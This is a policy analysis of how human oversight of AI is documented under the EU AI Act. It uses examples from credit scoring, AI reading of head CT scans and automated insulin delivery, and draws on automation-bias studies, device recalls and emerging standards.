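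In its impact assessment, the bank could accurately write that trained loan officers review every application near the cut-off. Article 27 requires a description of oversight "according to the instructions for use", so repeating the provider's wording seems to be enough. The bank must also state how often it will use the tool, which might reveal the volume of applications, but it doesn't have to state the number of officers. The authority would then have two consistent documents but no way to tell that the review they describe is barely possible.

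The bank has the opposite problem, because it can't see inside the model. Its officers need to know where the tool tends to be wrong, for example if it underrates self-employed applicants. The provider must cover accuracy for specific groups in the technical documentation, but that file goes to the authorities, and the Act gives the bank no general right to it. The instructions for use have to include performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If the provider leaves the weakness out of the instructions, the bank's officers will watch for the wrong errors, even if they are competent and have full authority.

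A contract can close much of this gap. The bank could send the provider its staffing plan and ask whether the oversight measures are realistic at that volume, and it could insist on seeing the accuracy figures for each group. The Act requires neither, although deployers must pass on relevant information from their monitoring. The gap also narrows if the bank builds the tool itself, or modifies a purchased one so substantially that the bank legally becomes the provider. The bank then holds the whole record, but has no outside supplier to question it.

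### When the duties apply

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the Omnibus's entry into force to 27 July 2026, three days after publication. The duties for systems listed in Annex III would have begun days later, but the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year.

| Use | Where the Act covers it | Duties apply from |
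|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Aviation | Aviation law, through Article 108 | No date |

For medical devices, the content of the duties is also unsettled. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. The articles it can limit include those on technical documentation, logging, instructions and oversight. A hospital may have to deal with both dates, because Annex III lists systems that triage emergency patients.

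Aviation has no date because the documentation duties don't apply to it directly. Annex III lists road traffic as critical infrastructure but not air traffic, and the aviation laws in Annex I cover airport security and drones. Since 27 July 2026, Article 108 has required the EU to take the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. What an air traffic service must write down will depend on those rules.

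A transitional rule may matter more than the delay. If the credit tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. If a provider sells a tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged, the provider and the bank might never have to write any of the records described here. Credit models need regular updating, so people will dispute which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

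### Standards and guidelines

The articles leave many details open, such as what "competence" means for a loan officer. European standards are supposed to supply some of them. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

These standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the missing standards were one reason for the Omnibus's postponement. The first standard to gain official status covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026.

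The oversight standard is much further behind. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the draft sent out for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Transparency and human oversight now have their own part, prEN 18229-3, which ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) lists as a new project approved on 11 March 2026. No later stage seems to have followed. Logging is further along, with a European draft and an international standard close to completion, but Smith (2026) pointed out in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither was final.

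Even a finished oversight standard would help mainly with the provider's part of the documentation. Its planned scope is organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may specify what a provider should include in the instructions, but is less likely to specify how many loan officers a bank needs for oversight.

Attempts to speed up the work have drawbacks. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes measures adopted in October 2025 that let drafts go straight to publication after a positive vote at the comment stage, without the usual formal vote. The measures also let small groups of already active experts finish delayed drafts. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman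 Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how these standards are made. Openness matters particularly for oversight because how much authority or training an overseer needs is partly a political question, and the people affected have an interest in the answer.

The Commission's guidance so far covers only which systems are high-risk. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission published drafts on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and took comments until 23 June. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission says in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that it will issue separate guidelines on the requirements themselves and on the obligations of providers and deployers. An organisation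 would need those guidelines to write its oversight records, though, like the drafts, they would probably not be binding.

### Two working aids

Organisations that want to start now can use unofficial or national material. The most detailed official aid on Article 14 is probably the guideline from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency. The guideline grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under regulators' supervision. It is not legally binding, and it mostly covers what to build and organise. The *TechOps* templates, which come from researchers at universities and companies including Volkswagen and Zalando, cover what to write.

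AESIA goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and gives practical measures for each. Its best idea is to counter automation bias by building in a "forced error mode", which amounts to a seeded-error test. This would give the bank evidence of whether its loan officers notice bad scores, which awareness training alone can't provide.

The guideline also sensibly divides responsibility between provider and deployer. The provider supplies a guide to governing the system in use, and the deployer adapts it to its own structure and procedures. The resulting governance model should involve managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and include regular risk reviews and training that ends with an assessment. In one worked example, a system awards social aid. Officials get information on its accuracy and on whether it treats similar families alike, technicians get the same information in technical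 form, and families get an explanation of why they were refused or received a certain amount. A bank could adapt most of this for loan applicants.

Parts of the guideline are out of date. It dates from 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus, and refers readers to prEN 18229-1 for oversight, which that draft no longer covers. The agency plans to update the guideline. The guideline also simplifies the division of responsibilities: the provider supplies oversight measures and the deployer implements them, whereas the Act allows a provider to rely entirely on measures built into the system.

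*TechOps* has separate templates for data, models and applications. The team responsible for each part completes its own template and refers to the others instead of repeating them. In the credit example, data specialists would document the loan histories used for training, model developers the scoring model, and the application team its intended use, limitations and interaction with users. Each version of a document stays fixed once written, so a later reader can reconstruct the system as it was when it scored a particular applicant, which is useful in a dispute.

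*TechOps* revised its templates after feedback from engineers, lawyers, managers and product specialists, then completed them for a dataset of skin tones, a model that picks out human silhouettes in photographs, and a system that monitors safety on construction sites. This was a better trial than the Dagstuhl template had, because the construction system was in use, but neither trial measured whether oversight improved.

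The templates would be more useful to a provider, and the Spanish guideline more useful to a deployer. A bank that buys its tool should start with the guideline and add the number of overseers, their caseload and their powers, which the Act leaves out.

There is little evidence yet of how well providers describe oversight in practice. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that check compliance with the Act, includes legal experts' judgments of 120 excerpts of technical documentation. A language model wrote the excerpts about fictional systems, so any faults the experts found in the oversight passages are not evidence of how well providers write their own. Better evidence will have to come from real documentation, which most providers have no legal duty to produce until December 2027 or later.

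## Radiology: AI reading of head CT scans

A head CT scan quickly shows whether a patient with a head injury or sudden weakness on one side is bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist reads the scan and writes a report, and emergency doctors, stroke teams and neurosurgeons act on it. Several companies sell AI tools that also analyse the scan and flag suspected bleeding or stroke.

Gaube and colleagues completed their template for a generic tool of this kind, whereas the imaging entries in the public repository Fabric describe real deployments. Of their four examples, this is the only one that includes the overseers' authority for all three kinds of oversight, so it is the best one for judging how much an outsider can learn from a full record.

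### The completed form

The task is to find bleeding, early signs of stroke, pressure on the brain and fluid build-up, alert the right team, and write a useful report. If the radiologist misses a bleed, the patient may reach a neurosurgeon too late. A false finding could lead to stroke treatment the patient doesn't need.

The tool moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist, marks suspect regions with outlines or heatmaps, gives a probability score and can draft the report. It performs worse when the patient moved during the scan or has had brain surgery, or when dense material causes streaks on the image (beam hardening). It can mistake harmless calcium deposits for blood, and it may perform poorly on scanners or patient groups unlike those in its training data. The form also lists fatigue from frequent false alarms and false reassurance from missed findings.

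Experience with real tools supports this list. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) reports that one tool missed 11 bleeds and raised 46 false alarms, 16 caused by calcium deposits and nine by beam hardening. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), the most common cause of false alarms was thickening of the membranes around the brain, which accounted for 35 of 101. The form covers this thickening only under "confounding anatomy".

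The form does not indicate how often the tool fails, though such figures exist for some products. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) followed three tools in routine use for more than 15 months. By its counts, they missed between 2.6% and 6.7% of abnormal scans. A radiologist who knew which end of that range applied to the local tool would have a better idea of how carefully to read each scan.

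The rest of the form fits into one table:

| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Reporting radiologists | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies |
| Signals | Flags, scores and heatmaps; the scan itself; disagreement between tool and radiologist | Alert rates, error patterns, clusters of overrides, incident reports, IT tickets, processing times | Audit findings, adverse events, negligence claims, reports from the other overseers |
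| Powers | Ignore, correct or override an output; stop displaying outputs; escalate urgently | Restrict or suspend the tool; require updates or retraining | Require retraining; restrict use; impose sanctions; withdraw certification |
| Review interval | Continuous during clinical work | Weekly or monthly, for example; also after incidents, updates or sudden changes | Periodic audits; also after serious incidents |
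| Written record | Clinically significant discrepancies, critical results, escalations | Audit reports, incident analyses, change records | Decisions, enforcement actions and reasons |

### What the form reveals

The reporting radiologist is both the tool's user and its only real-time overseer. The form provides for no second check unless the radiologist asks for one. The radiologist also has to meet turnaround targets, which appear in the task layer but not among the constraints on oversight.

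Gaube and colleagues note that hospitals may send out-of-hours scans to outside teleradiology companies, which may use different AI tools. The oversight layer doesn't mention these companies, so a reader can't tell who reviews their tools' errors or whether the hospital's senior radiologists would hear about those errors.

Fixed escalation rules apply to critical findings, but radiologists otherwise decide whether to accept, reject or ignore an output. This discretion is reasonable, since no rule could anticipate every image. The problem is that radiologists document a disagreement with the tool only if it is clinically significant, and they don't have to document agreement at all.

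Suppose the tool finds nothing on a scan that shows a thin layer of blood, and the radiologist, reassured, reports the scan as normal. The two agree, so there is no discrepancy to record. The systemic section lists audit logs of AI outputs and clinicians' responses, but in those logs this scan looks the same as every scan that both correctly passed as normal. The mistake is discovered only if someone rereads the scan or the patient gets worse. The entry on assessing risk doesn't help, because it triggers closer scrutiny only when someone disagrees with the tool.

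Systemic oversight is supposed to pick up patterns that individual radiologists miss, but it depends partly on the tool's vendor. The form lists "vendor dependency" as a constraint and the vendor's platform as a source of data. Senior radiologists may see the alert rate jump without knowing that the vendor has changed a threshold. They have the authority to demand retraining, but if only the vendor can do it, whether they can enforce that demand depends on the contract. The only strong measure a hospital can take without the vendor is to suspend the tool.

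The compliance section groups hospital compliance officers and national regulators under a single list of powers. A compliance officer can't withdraw a device's certification, and a regulator is unlikely to follow one hospital's audit findings month by month. A hospital that adapts the form should separate the two roles.

### Do radiologists catch the tool's errors?

The arrangement depends on radiologists noticing when the tool is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving readers AI outputs that contain known errors.

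In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammogram cases twice, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 false alarms. Readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers missed by the tool when they worked without it, and 39% when they used it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often when they used it.

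The false alarms did not have this effect. Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of those cases with the tool and 21% without it. The images were evidently difficult. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked without the tool and two wrongly marked with it. The researchers concluded that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms.

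This pilot was small and had a far higher share of errors than a working tool would produce. Every reader worked unaided first, but that order doesn't easily explain the drop, because having seen the cases before should have helped them the second time. If the result carries over to head CT, the most dangerous error is the tool's failure to flag a bleed, which is also the error the form is worst at recording.

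An experiment in Milan tested whether timing and explanations make a difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one step on a scale of suspicion without telling the radiologists.

- When the altered advice came first, readers followed it in 36.1% of cases, or 17.8% with heatmaps.
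- When it came after their own reading, they abandoned a correct view for it in 33.9% of cases, or 17.2% with heatmaps.
- When the advice was unaltered, accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided.

The head CT form relies on heatmaps and similar aids to help radiologists spot wrong outputs, and these results give that some support. But the heatmap phase came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement, and the form includes a warning that heatmaps can mislead. The researchers suggest that radiologists read each scan unaided and document their impression before seeing the AI's advice. The second result shows that reading first doesn't fully protect against bad advice. The form should still include this step, because a written first impression would at least provide a record when someone changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

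Experience seems to help radiologists resist false AI findings, but not reliably. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 scans of brain arteries, half of which contained at least one false AI finding. Trainees rated the wrongly flagged arteries as certainly clear 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. The most experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time both with and without AI. Trainees also gained the most from the tool's correct findings, and the share of aneurysms they detected across all the scans rose from 69% to 100%.

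*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system misled even experts. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the system gave the right category and 45.5% when it gave the wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

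Two of the radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. On the head CT form, radiologists have full authority to override the tool, but an auditor would need to ask them whether they feel free to use that authority.

A more hopeful result comes from *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), in which a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI tool. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader, however, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the tool raised more false alarms. Even so, people evidently can be sceptical of a machine's opinion when their role is to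 check it, but the head CT form has no separate second reader.

### Evidence from head CT itself

*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for the form. Ten radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and five radiographers from four NHS trusts each read 150 head CT scans, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI tool qER. With the tool, they caught 89.7% of scans with critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%. But they correctly cleared 78.9% of normal scans, down from 84.5%.

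In signal detection terms, the tool mainly changed the readers' response bias, making them more willing to report an abnormality but not much better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. On these pooled figures, d′, which measures that ability, rises only from about 2.0 to 2.1, and Novak and colleagues found no statistically significant change in their own measure of overall accuracy. This may still be a good trade-off in emergency care, because a missed bleed usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

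However, the study provides little evidence about oversight. It excluded scans with metal artefacts or signs of earlier brain surgery because these were known to make the tool inaccurate. The form lists both among the failure modes that radiologists should watch for. On its default settings, the tool detected only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue, and readers using it got no better at finding them. Qure.ai, which makes the tool, supported the study.

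Novak and colleagues also didn't report separate results for scans the tool got right and scans it got wrong, and an average over both can hide a failure of oversight. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. A tool that is usually right would therefore raise average accuracy even if people became worse at catching its mistakes.

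All these experiments tested readers in artificial conditions, and most had few participants, so their error rates don't transfer directly to a working hospital. They do show that "a radiologist reviews every output" is weak evidence that anyone catches the errors. A hospital needs its own figures, for instance from seeded-error tests.

### Losing the skill to read unaided

Regular use of AI might also erode the skill that overseers need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using an AI detection tool in some of their other procedures. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95%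 confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or large.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients or doctors to the two periods, so other things may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Exposure to AI was still linked with lower detection in a statistical analysis that accounted for patients' age and sex, but the analysis could not adjust for differences that nobody measured.

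A later trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period of AI use. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
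|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This trial wasn't randomised either, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured unaided performance at different times, which could explain their conflicting results. Budzyń and colleagues measured it while doctors were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian trial measured it after the tool was removed. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

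Both situations could arise in a radiology department. If scans stop reaching the AI server for an afternoon, which the form lists as a failure mode, radiologists who use the tool every day must suddenly work without it, much as in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. If the hospital suspends the tool for months, the Norwegian results are more relevant. Neither study tested radiologists, so a hospital would have to test its own by having them read a sample of scans without AI from time to time. The Dagstuhl template has no prompt for recording the results.

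### Documents hospitals already use

Some of the information needed for the template belongs in documents that hospitals may already keep. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026) covers AI products that healthcare organisations buy from outside companies, from the decision to consider AI through to the product's retirement. The guide is voluntary, and the Council is a coalition of private US healthcare organisations that advises the government.

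Under the guide, hospitals rate each product's impact as low, medium, high or critical. The head CT tool is hard to rate because it both supports the radiologist's diagnosis and reorders the worklist. The guide lists clinical decision support in which clinicians make the final decision as an example of medium impact, and "AI-driven triage systems" as an example of high impact. A hospital that described only the diagnostic support could rate the tool medium, which would affect what review the governance committee requires. The definition of medium impact also assumes that validation processes catch errors, and the mammography experiments give reason to doubt that a radiologist's review is enough to catch them.

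The guide is strongest on vendor dependency. It recommends contracts that require vendors to be open about their products, give advance notice of changes and take part in joint validation. It also recommends procedures for returning to an earlier version of a model, and an inventory of all AI in use, which could reveal the tools that teleradiology companies use at night.

An appendix provides a RACI matrix, which shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each activity. The matrix would fill the template's prompts on responsibility and coordination, but not the one on authority.

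DCB0160, an NHS clinical safety standard, also applies to English hospitals that deploy health IT. The 2018 version requires a hospital to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician. The hospital must also keep a hazard log that lists what could harm patients, how likely and severe the harm would be, and which controls reduce the risk. A safety case report sets out why the system is safe enough to use. The standard therefore makes a particular person answerable, whereas the head CT form lists only roles. The standard also requires a method for rating risk, which the template leaves open.

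| Template field | Health Sector Coordinating Council guide | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Task and its risks | Justification of the use case | Hazard log |
| AI system's limitations | Vendor's test documents; information on training data and possible biases | Causes of each hazard |
| Oversight personnel | Responsibility matrix; training checklist | Clinical Safety Officer |
| Oversight organisation | Governance body; vendor contract | Safety case report |
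| Monitor | Plan for ongoing performance monitoring | Hazard log, kept up to date during use |
| Assess risk | Four impact levels | Likelihood and severity ratings |
| Intervene | Incident response; return to an earlier model | Controls for each hazard |

Both documents cover the product as a whole, so neither would normally record an individual scan on which the radiologist and the tool made the same mistake. But a hospital could enter "tool and radiologist both miss a bleed" as a hazard in the hazard log, have a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans that the tool and the first radiologist had both passed as normal, and log how many bleeds turned up. The sample would have to be large, because if one in 500 of those scans contained a missed bleed, a sample of 200 would contain none about two-thirds of the time.

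## Automated insulin delivery: the patient as overseer

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can bring on seizures and unconsciousness. An automated insulin delivery system makes most of the small dosing decisions, and the patient usually checks them. Unlike a radiologist, the patient is on duty at all hours and gets hurt when a check fails.

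### How a hybrid closed-loop system works

The system has three parts. A continuous glucose monitor sends readings from a sensor under the skin to a pump or phone. A control algorithm uses the readings and their trend to predict glucose levels, and a pump delivers insulin under the skin. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, most systems predict 30 to 60 minutes ahead and commonly adjust the dose every five minutes.

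The closed loop covers background insulin, which the body needs even without food. The algorithm reduces or stops the flow when it predicts low glucose and adds more when it predicts high glucose. The loop is "hybrid" because the user still has to enter the amount of carbohydrate in a meal so that the pump can give a larger dose, called a bolus. One current system, the iLet, only requires the user to announce the meal in rough terms.

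The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so its readings lag behind blood glucose when levels change quickly, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains. The pump also can't remove insulin it has already delivered. If glucose keeps falling after the pump has stopped, the patient has to eat or drink sugar.

Automation reduces overnight episodes of low blood glucose but does not eliminate them. *Characterizing Glycemic Control and Sleep in Adults with Long-Standing Type 1 Diabetes* cites a randomised trial in which automatically suspending insulin delivery cut the share of nights with an episode from 30% to 18%.

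### The completed form

In the form by Gaube and colleagues, the real-time overseer is mainly the patient, and occasionally a parent, another caregiver or a school nurse. None of them works for the manufacturer or the clinic, so they fit awkwardly into a framework designed for organisations that appoint their overseers. The real-time organisation box contains only "As above", which presumably refers to the clinics that prescribe and configure the system and the manufacturers that provide training and support. A reader can't tell who takes over when the patient is ill or asleep.

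The patient, by contrast, has full authority to override a suggested dose, change the glucose target or switch the automation off. But according to the same form, the system often adjusts background insulin while the user sleeps, and the frequency of monitoring is continuous, several times an hour. Patients cannot monitor the system while asleep, so a more accurate entry for the night would be "only if an alarm wakes the patient". Sleep removes what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and self-control, although patients keep their formal authority.

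The form also calls for patients to compare readings with symptoms such as shakiness and sweating. Some people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel these symptoms, so they depend on the device even when awake.

Specially trained clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers and data scientists are responsible for systemic oversight. Clinicians review the data about every three months, or after an incident, and adjust the patient's settings. Manufacturers can change the software. The form records this only as "manufacturers push firmware updates", without specifying whether patients get notice, can refuse an update or can return to an earlier version.

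Recent recalls show why that matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists a March 2026 correction to the iLet. Two versions of its software could delay sensor readings and then switch to dosing without them. In that mode, the pump did not reduce or stop insulin for low glucose unless the user entered a blood glucose reading. The FDA gave the cause as "software change control".

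FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes an earlier defect that made pumps misjudge glucose trends around gaps in the sensor data. Tandem, the manufacturer, told users to turn the automation off immediately. Only 85 of the listed pumps were in circulation, but a less serious recall that Tandem began that August, over a defect in later software versions, covered 122,958 units (RegDataLab, 2025). Patients can't easily oversee software whose faults change from one version to the next.

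### Filling in the compliance layer

The team left out compliance oversight, which the template allows, but much of the material for it already exists. The overseers would be the manufacturer's quality and regulatory staff and the FDA or its counterparts elsewhere. In the EU, they would also include notified bodies, regardless of what happens to the AI Act's delayed duties for medical devices.

The main records would be the device's approval, reports of injuries and malfunctions, software change records, and recalls. The FDA's public recall entry for the 85 Tandem pumps, for example, lists the clearance number, the software version, the date the company acted, the defect and its cause, the instructions to users, and whether the recall is still open. It doesn't show how many of the 85 users turned the automation off, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

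The form would also need to separate the manufacturer's powers from the regulator's. The manufacturer initiated the larger Tandem recall voluntarily, while the FDA's role includes classifying recalls by seriousness. An entry such as "regulators can recall devices" would not show how much depends on the company noticing and reporting the fault.

### One low at night

Suppose a woman overestimates the carbohydrate in her dinner and goes to bed with too much insulin still active. At 2.30 a.m. her glucose is 95 mg/dL and falling. The algorithm predicts that it will drop below 70, the usual threshold for a low, and stops the background insulin. The dinner dose keeps working, and by 3 a.m. the reading is 66. If everything works, the oversight cycle runs as follows:

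1. **Monitor:** her phone sounds an alarm, and she wakes and sees the reading and a downward arrow.
2. **Assess:** she feels shaky, which matches the reading, and the app shows that plenty of insulin is still active.
3. **Decide:** she concludes that stopping the pump won't be enough.
4. **Intervene:** she drinks some juice, then checks her glucose again 15 minutes later.

The form does not list drinking juice as an option. Its options are to accept the system's recommendation, give a manual dose of insulin, change the target, check with a fingerstick or disable the automation. Another entry adds suspending the pump, which has already happened here. More insulin would lower her glucose further, and none of the other options would raise it quickly. The omission is probably a mistake, but a team could have caught it by acting out a single night using only the form.

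A **silent phone** breaks the cycle at the monitoring step. The woman still has some protection because the pump has stopped the background insulin, but she sleeps on while the dinner dose lowers her glucose further. Even a loud alarm may not wake her. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* notes that night alarms may disturb a partner more than the wearer, who often stays asleep.

A lost signal disables both the monitoring step and the automation. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* notes that when existing closed-loop systems fail, they revert to the user's preset background rate. In this example, the pump could start delivering insulin again while her glucose was falling, with no new reading to trigger a low-glucose alarm. At best she would get a connection warning, which is easy to dismiss at 3 a.m. The form lists communication failures under both the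 AI system and oversight technology, but doesn't note that one fault can disable both.

The assessment no longer holds if the sensor reading is false. If the patient lies on the sensor, the pressure can produce a false low, so the pump stops unnecessarily and the alarm wakes her. If she then drinks juice without a fingerstick check, her glucose may go too high. A falsely high reading is more dangerous, because the algorithm may add insulin and no low alarm will sound.

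False alarms also affect later nights. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* reports that about 70% of parents and caregivers of children using glucose monitors rated their sleep as fairly bad or very bad. It suggests that tired families are less willing to respond at night, when low blood glucose is most urgent.

The cycle can also fail because of the harm she is supposed to prevent. If her glucose falls far enough, she may lose consciousness and be unable to oversee the system. The record for someone who lives alone should show who else, if anyone, gets the alarm.

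### When the alert makes no sound

In May 2025 Dexcom began recalling glucose receivers, handheld devices that display readings and sound alarms. Defective foam or an assembly error could disconnect the speaker from the circuit board, according to the FDA recall record. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* puts the fault in the most serious category and reports at least 56 injuries and no deaths. The recall covered 602,445 receivers for the G7 monitor (RecallCheck, 2025) and 36,824 for the older G6 (RecallCheck, *Dexcom G6 Glucose Receiver*, 2025).

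MedTech Dive reported 112 complaints and an incidence of 0.015% among the affected receivers. This rate includes only reported faults, so the true rate could be higher. Someone who sleeps through a silent alarm and wakes up feeling fine may never find out that it failed.

This risk belongs under the template's prompt on failure modes, in the part on real-time oversight technology. The team's entry lists inaccurate sensors, signal loss and flat batteries, but omits alarms that the device triggers correctly and nobody can hear. If the entry included them, readers would at least know to ask how patients test their alarms. Dexcom advised users to test the speaker at every charge, but warned that a speaker that beeps may still fail later.

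Phones add further ways to miss an alert. In a February notice, the FDA (2025) listed "do not disturb" modes, apps that go into "deep sleep" after a period without use, new headphones or car audio, and operating system updates that the medical app doesn't support. The notice didn't say how many cases there had been. The FDA advised patients to check their alert settings at least once a month and to turn off automatic updates until they have confirmed that the new version is compatible. A comment in JUCM suggested that making patients responsible for compatibility "could be an impossible task".

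Alarms can also cause harm. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns faulty speaker wiring in Tandem's t:slim X2 pump that could stop insulin delivery. The University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries, with no deaths.

The injury count is far higher in a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that the FDA announced in November 2026. These pumps can detect a blockage that isn't there, sound an alarm and stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. The insulin form mentions the risk that patients fail to notice a real blockage, but not the risk that the pump detects a false one.

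### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame in a similar way. This "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. She developed the idea by studying well-known accidents and their media coverage. Naughton, in *Moral crumple zones*, applies it to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. In such cases, the public may blame a person who had only limited control over the system.

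The insulin patient fits this description in some ways. She formally has the final say, but she doesn't control the speaker, the pump's software or her phone's operating system. During the false blockage alarms, insulin delivery depended on her response. If she slept through one, the event log might show an alarm unanswered for several hours, which would look like neglect. A school nurse or parent is even closer to Elish's operators, because the person harmed is a child and other people may look for someone to blame.

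The recalls offer some evidence against the argument. In the software cases, the FDA attributed the fault to the manufacturer's design changes or change control, and Dexcom offered free replacements for its receivers. The phone notice supports Elish more, since it attributes missed alerts to phones that are "not configured correctly" and gives patients a list of tasks. But the FDA was also working with manufacturers to test the settings. The risk of unfair blame is probably greatest when one alarm fails in one home, because there may never be enough similar reports to prompt a recall.

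Another objection is that patients want this authority and use it. Some have built their own insulin systems from open-source software, without regulatory approval. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* attributes the popularity of these systems partly to customisation and flexible glucose targets, and finds the appeal strongest among experienced users and parents. Commercial systems offer some of the same control. The CamAPS FX app, described in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, lets users set targets from 80 to 198 mg/dL and change them for periods as short as half an hour. If a manufacturer removed these powers to spare patients from blame, patients could no longer correct a dose they knew was wrong.

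This is a good reason to keep the override, but people who build their own systems are not typical patients. *Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology* describes young people who turned off their alarms because the alarms disrupted school. A patient who wants to choose her own glucose target also hasn't agreed to be responsible for a broken speaker. Elish's argument is therefore weak for doses that patients knowingly choose, but much stronger for faults they couldn't have noticed.

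The record could reflect this difference by listing, beside the patient's authority, who is responsible for the things that authority depends on. The manufacturer would be responsible for the speaker and software, the clinic for the initial settings, and the patient for carbohydrate entries and for responding to alarms she can hear. The event log should show whether each alarm reached the phone and whether the phone was muted, so that an investigator could tell whether the patient ignored an alarm or it never sounded.

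## Banking: credit decisions and model risk records

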